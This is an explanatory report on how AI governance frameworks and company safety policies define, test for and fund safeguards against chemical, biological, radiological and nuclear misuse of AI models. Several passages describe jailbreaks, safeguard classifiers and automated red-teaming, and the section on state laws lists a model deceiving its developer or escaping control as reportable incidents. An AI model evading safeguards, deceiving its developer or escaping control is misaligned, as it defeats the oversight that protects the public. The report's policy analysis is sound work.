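# How AI Governance Frameworks Name and Fund Biological and Other Mass-Casualty Misuse Risks

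## What it means to name and to fund a weapons risk

Companies, legislatures and government agencies that write rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) commonly single out the risk that a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Naming that risk means writing it into a rule, so that somebody has to look for it. Funding it means providing the staff, computers and money to look for it and act on the findings. Either can easily happen without the other. For example, a government can require a test without providing money for it, and a company can pay for years of testing that no law requires.

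### The hazards and their labels

The usual abbreviation for the four hazards is CBRN. Radiological and nuclear hazards are listed separately because a radiological device only spreads radioactive material, while a nuclear weapon produces a nuclear explosion. CBRNE adds an E for high-yield explosives, as in *CBRNE*, a public information page from the Washington, D.C., health department.

"Weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) is a narrower term than CBRN. NATO's *Weapons of mass destruction (WMD)* defines one as a weapon that employs CBRN materials and can cause widespread devastation and loss of life. In NATO's usage, WMD refers to an intent to cause large-scale harm, while CBRN refers to the type of substance, whatever its origin. A leaking chlorine tank is therefore a CBRN hazard but not a WMD. NATO members likewise used their CBRN defence equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

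The terms CBRN and WMD are not used consistently. CPNI's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) threats*, a British government guide to protective security, reserves CBRN for malicious use. In *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, Franklin complains that American agencies treat WMD, CBRN and CBRNE as synonyms although the differences affect policy. People who write about AI mostly say CBRN but mean something closer to WMD, since they worry mainly about people who want to cause mass casualties.

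Biological risks often get separate treatment. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so the harm can grow long after the release and far from it, whereas the damage from a chemical agent is roughly proportional to its quantity. The materials are small, and biological work needs no equivalent of the industrial plant required to enrich uranium. Most of the knowledge is also dual-use, meaning the same training and methods serve vaccine research and weapons work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a briefing for US legislators, the Congressional Research Service notes that this dual-use character makes the risks hard to evaluate. These reasons apply to some biological agents more than others. Ricin, a toxin that CPNI counts as biological, does not spread from person to person, and in that respect it behaves like a chemical agent.

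### Models, tools and uplift

A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or agent, can do many tasks, including some in biology. A biological AI tool is a specialised model that learns from biological data and designs or predicts proteins or genetic sequences. One fear is that a chatbot might coach a beginner through work they couldn't do alone. A biological tool is of little use to a beginner but might let an expert design something new. The Congressional Research Service reports a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that current screening tools could miss AI-designed DNA sequences of concern.

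The boundary between the two is blurring, because researchers now use AI together with design tools and in laboratories that run experiments with little human involvement. But the Congressional Research Service cautions that someone has to synthesise and test a design before anyone knows whether it works, and that it may well fail.

Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with the best other resources, such as the internet. Measuring it requires a comparison, so a model's raw test score is not enough. In an invented example, 20 of 100 beginners complete a step using the internet, and 30 of 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

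A model's effect on a whole project depends on how many steps it helps with. If a project has five independent steps and a beginner has a 20 per cent chance at each, his chance of finishing is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If the model raises his chance to 30 per cent on one step, his chance of finishing rises to about 0.05 per cent. If it does so on all five, his chance of finishing rises to 0.24 per cent, nearly eight times the starting figure. A modest uplift on each step can therefore produce a large relative uplift overall while the absolute chance stays low, and it is easy to quote one of these facts without the other.

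### Executive Order 14110 and the Seoul commitments

Much of the vocabulary of later frameworks was already present in two documents from 2023 and 2024. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that:

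- learns from broad data and applies across many contexts
- has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts)
- performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The first example of such a task was making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use CBRN weapons. A model with the underlying ability met the definition even if it had safeguards.

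The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had to use the act to require developers to report their training plans, security measures and test results. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, those results had to include anything the company had found about models lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. The interim requirement did not list chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so biology had priority even in this early text. It also covered only tests that the company had chosen to run.

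The reporting rule initially applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold was a sensible way to cover smaller specialised tools, but it fit poorly with the definition, since a model of DNA sequences has not learned from broad data and does not apply across many contexts.

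President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, picks out models by their cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish safety policies, as several developers had begun to do in September 2023. The UK government announced the commitments in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and the full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy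 a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

The commitments refer to "severe risks" without mentioning chemical or biological weapons, and each company decides which risks count as severe. Governments were more specific at the same summit, where 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including help in building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*.

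Signatories delivered unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that four more companies had signed and that twelve companies had published policies by March 2025. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

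### Four ways to name the risk

A framework can define a weapons risk in law, put it on a list, describe a capability that triggers action, or track it as a category for every model. The choice determines what a developer must do. Suppose a developer has just tested two models on biology, one weak and one strong.

California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, and the first kind listed is expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

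A definition imposes obligations only through the duties that use the term. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise its assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, whether the model is weak or strong. The developer breaks the law if what it publishes is materially false.

The definition also excludes information that a person could get in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model, and somebody will probably dispute the limits of that exclusion. It amounts to an uplift test with a fixed baseline, since a developer can cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the information was already available.

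When a framework lists a risk, developers who follow it can't choose whether to assess that risk. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI) is voluntary, and gives companies a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers who follow the Code must always assess four specified risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must write up CBRN even for a weak model that they are sure poses no such risk. CBRN is therefore a standing priority, assessed in every cycle without a new decision to include it.

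A capability threshold places much less of a burden on a developer whose model is weak. Suppose the developer's policy, like the Seoul commitments, says that once a model can give a beginner serious help towards a biological weapon, the developer will release it only with certain safeguards. The developer must test each model enough to know whether it has reached that threshold, but needs the safeguards only for models that have. The policy's effect then depends almost entirely on how the threshold is worded and who judges the test results. Under a voluntary policy, the company usually does both.

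Tracking a risk category requires developers to grade every model on it, so that they can detect a rise before it reaches the level at which safeguards start. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the four risks on the EU's list. OpenAI describes the document as "focused on specific regulatory obligations", so it appears to have taken these categories from the EU's list.

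In practice, drafters combine these devices. California's law, for example, requires large developers to describe their own thresholds, so the statute relies on wording that companies write. The combination still leaves a gap, because the Seoul commitments, the California law and the EU code apply only to general-purpose models. Biological AI tools can fall outside all three, though Biden's order would have covered the larger ones.

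### Three ways to pay for it

A budget line is money that a legislature approves for a stated purpose. An American president cannot create one by executive order, because only Congress can appropriate money. Executive Order 14110 therefore directed the Energy Department to plan the development of tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI models, but to carry out that plan only as far as "available appropriations" allowed.

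Trump's 2026 order has the same gap. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it must lead under the order.

A rule can instead make the developer pay by imposing a duty that costs money to meet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories to the EU code commit to "allocating appropriate resources" to the people who manage systemic risk, and to resourcing their incident reporting in line with the severity of the incident. The firm whose model creates the risk then bears the cost for as long as the duty lasts. But neither "appropriate" nor "sufficient resources", the phrase in the Seoul text, specifies an amount, so a developer could decide that two biologists are enough, or that it needs twenty.

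The remaining route is a voluntary contribution, in cash or in kind (computing credits, model access or staff time). Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. Such access may be worth more than money, because even a well-funded government tester cannot examine an unreleased model unless the company shares it. But it depends on the company's continued goodwill, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not include every frontier developer. Cash contributions can be fairly small. OpenAI, for example, has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal way past ChatGPT's biosafety safeguards.

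### Four views, and where they part

People who agree that the risk deserves a name still disagree about who should own it and where the money should go.

- Developers should name the risk and police it themselves. They see a model's abilities before anyone else does, and can revise a threshold faster than a parliament can amend a law.
- Legislatures should write the risk into law, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.
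- Governments should treat the risk as a defence task. Armed forces already train for CBRN attacks, and NATO members agreed a common CBRN defence policy in June 2022.
- Funders should put the money into defences outside the model, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA. These work whichever model an attacker used, or if he used none.

A policy can combine obligations on developers with measures that would help society withstand biological and cyber threats. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 includes both, according to the Congressional Research Service.

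Views differ on four points. The first is how much AI adds to a would-be attacker's ability. If it adds little, money spent on model safeguards would do more good on defences that stop attackers of every kind. The second is how broad the category should be. A biology-first rule concentrates scarce experts on the hazard that can spread, while a rule for all CBRN weapons avoids leaving a gap that someone else could use. The third is whether the money will last, since legislatures can cut a budget line and companies can withdraw a contribution. The fourth is which military and alliance arrangements could work with private developers, who own the models and sell them to the public.

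## The case for developers naming and policing the risk themselves

Developers can test a model before anyone else, including a version without safeguards, which shows what the model would offer someone who got past them. After release, they hold the records of what users ask, so they can see whether anyone is seeking help with a weapon and whether the safeguards are working. A regulator would have to ask for all this information. Developers can also act quickly, because most of the safeguards are software on their own computers.

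In October 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a plan for safeguards against CBRN misuse that relies heavily on this inside position. It had four layers:

- access controls, which fit the safeguards to the type of user
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones
- slower monitoring, in which other models examine finished answers more thoroughly
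- a rapid response to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), in which staff retrain the classifiers against each new one.

The last three layers need live traffic, which an outsider doesn't have. A company can plausibly retrain a classifier within days, and no legislature works that fast. But the plan describes intentions, sets no deadline for repairs, and contains no record of repairs being made.

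Companies also acted before legislators did. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards the policy required for more capable models, four months before California passed Senate Bill 53. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post on the policy's latest overhaul, Anthropic claims that the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. It also says these voluntary policies helped inform the laws that now require such frameworks. Anthropic is assessing its own policy, but the order of events is consistent with its account.

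Under self-policing, developers also pay for the safeguards, at least those on the model. Anthropic reports that it could put the 2025 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but warns that this may not be true of stronger ones. Its policy assigns the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" but doesn't specify an amount.

### Where the companies draw the line

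The thresholds below come from three documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards (the reports published with each model). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked" level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical.

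| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon, and use it | No baseline stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 |
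| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody at all | Enable a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention | No baseline stated |
| Google tracked level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |
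| Google critical level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Add to expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish a beginner who wants a known weapon from a skilled team that wants a new one. Google instead sorts risks by the size of the harm, so a single level can cover both known and new weapons.

CB-2 is a very high threshold. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that, without the model, would still need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. To meet it, the model must be able to replace that specialist at every stage from designing the agent to releasing it, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

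The baselines in the last column of the table matter because small improvements add up. Suppose every new model is slightly better than the best one already on sale. If testers compared each model with whatever the public could use that day, none would show much uplift, even after ten such steps had made the whole industry's models dangerous. A baseline fixed in 2021 or 2023 avoids this problem.

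Google's framework fixes the baseline for the threshold, but it lets staff consider rivals' models later, when they decide whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk. That is correct for one company at a given moment, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

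Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Before Google releases a model that has reached the critical level, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must accept it. Google's framework also recommends security that can resist insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends nothing stronger because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Google can forgo even this level of security if it decides that the benefits of publishing the model outweigh the risks.

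The frameworks that the other large developers published in 2025 differ more in wording than in idea. Amazon's threshold was a model that could enable a non-expert to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably. Microsoft graded models from low to critical risk. Meta kept its top level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that merely matched what was already available might not count. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This limit is easy to check, but it measures how often a model refuses. A model that refuses 96 per cent of restricted queries may still be very helpful when it answers the others.

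Some companies now keep separate documents for regulators, as OpenAI does with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic also addresses California's law in a separate compliance framework, while its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms than the law requires, such as existential threats. Companies can usually change their voluntary documents as they like, so readers need to check which document a promise is in.

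### From a test to a safeguard

The 2025 release of Claude Opus 4 shows how a company gets from test results to a decision. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers the model's biology tests, which included trials that measured uplift, probing by outside experts, long virology tasks and questions about weapons knowledge. After these tests, the company still could not rule out that the model gave a beginner serious help. It released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, a package of classifiers, monitoring and security controls.

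Later models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the results don't establish that the risk is high either, because a model that passes a written test may still be little help to somebody in a laboratory. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found those results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished.

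Given that ambiguity, the company decides which way to err. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. This wording commits the company to act as if the model had crossed the CB-1 line, without claiming that it has. The card finds no greater chemical or biological risk than with Claude Mythos 5, an earlier and very capable model, and applies the ASL-3 protections that the company already used for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 also treats that model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

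OpenAI had made a similar choice in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks by itself, as High in biology and chemistry. The company said that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. Neither company waited for proof at the lower threshold. This is the best evidence that self-policing can work, because both adopted burdensome safeguards that they could have argued were not yet required.

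By contrast, when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 against the higher threshold, CB-2, in June 2026, it concluded that the model did not cross it, even though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The finding for Opus 5 rests partly on a comparison with Mythos 5, so it is only as reliable as that less certain judgement.

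A finding that CB-2 had been reached would change little in what Anthropic has promised to do on its own. It would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying threats, and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting it alone, but its regular risk reports must discuss whether it has crossed each threshold and whether it meets the matching standard, so a CB-2 finding would probably force it to describe any shortfall in public.

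### Trusted access

Because much of biology is dual-use, a classifier that blocks weapons work will also block some legitimate research. Companies deal with this through trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public doesn't get.

Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, the company would investigate a prospective partner's general trustworthiness and the benefit of its proposed use, then adjust the safeguards for that partner. The vetting makes up for the weaker filter. The version of the policy that took effect the same month applied this reasoning to testing. A system open to everybody had to survive intensive attempts to break its safeguards, while one for sufficiently trusted users needed access controls and monitoring instead. Exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users are now a standard part of ASL-3.

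Different settings for different users are much better for biologists than a single setting for everybody, which would have to be either strict enough to obstruct them or loose enough to help an attacker. This approach also suits the view that developers should police the risk themselves, because the company already has a contract with the user and can monitor how they use the model.

However, vetting gives the company a conflict of interest, because it has to decide who counts as a legitimate biologist and loses a sale whenever it rejects an applicant. Credentials are also a poor guide to intentions. A trained scientist at a respected institution passes the checks easily but could do a great deal of harm if he wanted to. Trusted access is therefore a better defence against the incompetent amateur of CB-1 than against the expert team of CB-2.

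### Who checks the company

Developers do most of the checking themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded that an automated system for attacking the company's own classifiers had met its goal almost three months early. The goal was to match or beat everyone who takes part in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The work is useful, and a government laboratory would struggle to do it without the company's help. But Anthropic set the target, built the system and judged the result.

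A developer that polices itself also judges its own breaches. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed several failures to follow its first policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. That is probably true, but it is unusual for the party that missed a deadline to have the power to extend it.

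Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway, they also need the approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

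Anthropic must arrange an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions, though the trust can also ask for one. A model that reached CB-2 would not trigger a review by itself, which is a strange gap in a policy that ranks biological weapons among the most serious risks.

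SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has reviewed Anthropic's unredacted chemical and biological risk report. Such a review partly answers the objection that outsiders must take the company's word, because the reviewer can see evidence the company withholds from the public for safety reasons. The policy's rules for external review protect independence fairly well. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it may publish its criticisms if it leaves out confidential details. Anthropic still picks the reviewer, although the trust must approve the choice.

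The broadest outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' written frameworks. It was done for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management, and used 65 weighted criteria based on principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each company was scored on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores, each supported by quotations and reasons.

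The twelve companies scored low, from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could do much better using practices that already exist. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent. Governance includes naming a risk officer and having auditors check the work, both of which other industries have done for decades. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The immaturity of AI science doesn't explain those zeros, though it is a reasonable excuse for a vague biological threshold.

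Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable", usually without measurable definitions, and companies tended to write that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping a company think than at helping outsiders hold it to account.

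The study measured only whether a document contains a commitment, without assessing whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A careful developer with a short policy could therefore score badly. The scoring also involved judgement, and a standard drawn from nuclear power is demanding for an industry whose first frameworks date from 2023. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

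### The rewriting of Anthropic's policy

The most serious objection to self-policing is that a company can rewrite its own promises, and Anthropic has done so. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model only if the model's abilities were well short of the thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that they were enough. These conditions applied regardless of what rivals did.

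Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-1 the first list still includes a firm commitment, to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The promises to delay a model moved to an appendix and became conditional on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
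- If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore reach CB-2, the more dangerous of the two weapons thresholds, without triggering any promise to delay. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but this describes its current thinking, and outsiders can't hold it to that.

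Anthropic's main reply is that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. The company had also hoped that a model's crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the biology tests were so ambiguous that it could never point to a clear crossing. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models may be impossible for one company, and Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the highest level of security is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it argues that an open rewrite was more honest.

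The last point and the one about security are fair, but the collective-action argument is weaker than it looks. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes, in which it stops and less careful developers carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up a commitment because of a problem it only predicted. Any developer, including the least careful, can make the same argument. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the view that developers should police themselves. If no company can be expected to be stricter than its rivals, somebody else has to set the rules for all of them. Anthropic accepts this, writing in its policy that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

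The blogger thezvi makes a different complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other. He writes that the new policy is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change its contents at any time. His description of the procedure is essentially correct. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

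Small edits can matter as much as a complete rewrite. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that standard's security requirements to exclude sophisticated insiders. It said it worried mainly about a jailbreak that gave many people access to an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of theft added little to that risk. In May 2026 it reworded CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' terms, the earlier text described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires a model that can replace a world-leading specialist, which is a higher bar in that respect. A few weeks later, Mythos 5 was found to be able to significantly help well-resourced attackers but not to cross CB-2.

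Neither edit proves bad faith. Anthropic said it made the second to match the threshold more closely to the threat it had in mind, and companies often discover that a definition is poor only when they have to apply it. But a company that wanted to avoid an inconvenient result would make similar edits at a similar time. Anthropic does at least publish a change log and marked-up copies of most versions, so outsiders can see what it altered. Some revisions also tightened the policy. The April 2026 version, for example, gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

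Anthropic has still held models back despite the policy's weaker promises. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause supports the view that developers can be trusted to act on the risks they see. But it applies only to Anthropic's releases, and a competitor with an equally capable model is free to keep selling it.

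## The case for writing the risk into law

Unlike Anthropic's pause, a statute applies to every developer that meets its definitions, including those that never made a voluntary promise, and a new chief executive can't repeal it. It also gives a public official grounds to take a company to court, whereas someone who catches a company breaking a voluntary policy can do little more than complain.

California's legislators made a similar argument when they passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). In the findings of the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, they credit the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice, but say that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. The legislature therefore required other developers to do what the more careful companies were already doing.

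A law can also ease the collective-action problem that Anthropic cited when it made its promises to delay conditional on what its competitors did. If every leading developer must take the same precaution, none falls behind the others by taking it. But this helps only where the law requires burdensome precautions, and American laws so far require few.

### One definition in three states

New York settled the final text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July. Both follow California's template closely, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They use California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its minimum harm and its reference to "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon.

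Anthropic and OpenAI set one threshold for helping beginners and another for helping skilled teams, but the California and Illinois definition covers expert-level help regardless of who receives it. Neither state's text defines "expert-level", so in practice developers will apply their own thresholds until a court has to interpret the term.

The definition also covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before its release, for instance if thieves could copy it from the company's servers. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as a national laboratory's own weapons research.

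The states share two tiers of coverage:

- A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Such a developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.
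- A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, counting its affiliates. Only these developers must have a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments.

A start-up with $100 million of revenue could therefore train a very capable model without having any framework for weapons risks.

The states differ more in how they supervise developers. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, and to the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. New York and Illinois also make large developers file disclosure statements and help pay for oversight. An earlier version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence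 Safety Measures Act* file set each developer's share in proportion to the agency's costs. Such fees are a sensible way to fund a regulator because the money doesn't depend entirely on the state's annual budget.

### What the European Union adds

The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach, regulating general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines by large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety and public security. Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles, gives CBRN risks and lower barriers to weapons development as examples, but the definition itself doesn't mention weapons.

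The safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice contains the detail. Its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks covers accidents as well as attacks. It applies when a model makes it significantly easier for malicious actors to obtain or use such weapons, or significantly increases the harm they could do. The entry sets no minimum number of deaths and covers help to experts as well as beginners.

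The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A provider that doesn't sign the code of practice still has these duties and must show another adequate way of meeting them.

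The EU differs from the state laws mainly in requiring mitigation directly. California requires a large developer to describe its approach to mitigation and then follow that description. Signatories to the EU code still choose their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

The penalties also differ widely. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A bill summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives the same maximums for New York. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million.

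### One alarming test result under each law

Suppose that in the spring of 2028, when all of Illinois's duties have taken effect, a developer with $2 billion of revenue tests a new general-purpose model that it trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer hasn't released the model, and nobody has used it to hurt anyone. The company's biologists conclude that, with its safeguards switched off, the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon.

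The obvious expectation is that the company must now tell the government urgently, but under the California and Illinois laws it doesn't have to. Their deadlines for urgent reports apply only to a "critical safety incident", which must be one of the following:

- unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
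- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A test result is none of these, so it doesn't start California's 15-day deadline or the 72-hour deadline in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The same is probably true of New York's 72-hour incident deadline, because its law follows the same template. This is the largest gap in the state laws, because a test result is most useful to a government before anybody has died.

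The authorities might learn the result another way. A large developer must send California and Illinois a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its *internal use* of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. New York requires similar quarterly summaries, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The summary clearly has to cover tests of what employees might do with a model, but arguably not tests of what customers might do after release, which include most weapons tests.

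One of the biologists could also report a danger. California protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. New York's final law omits whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) points out.

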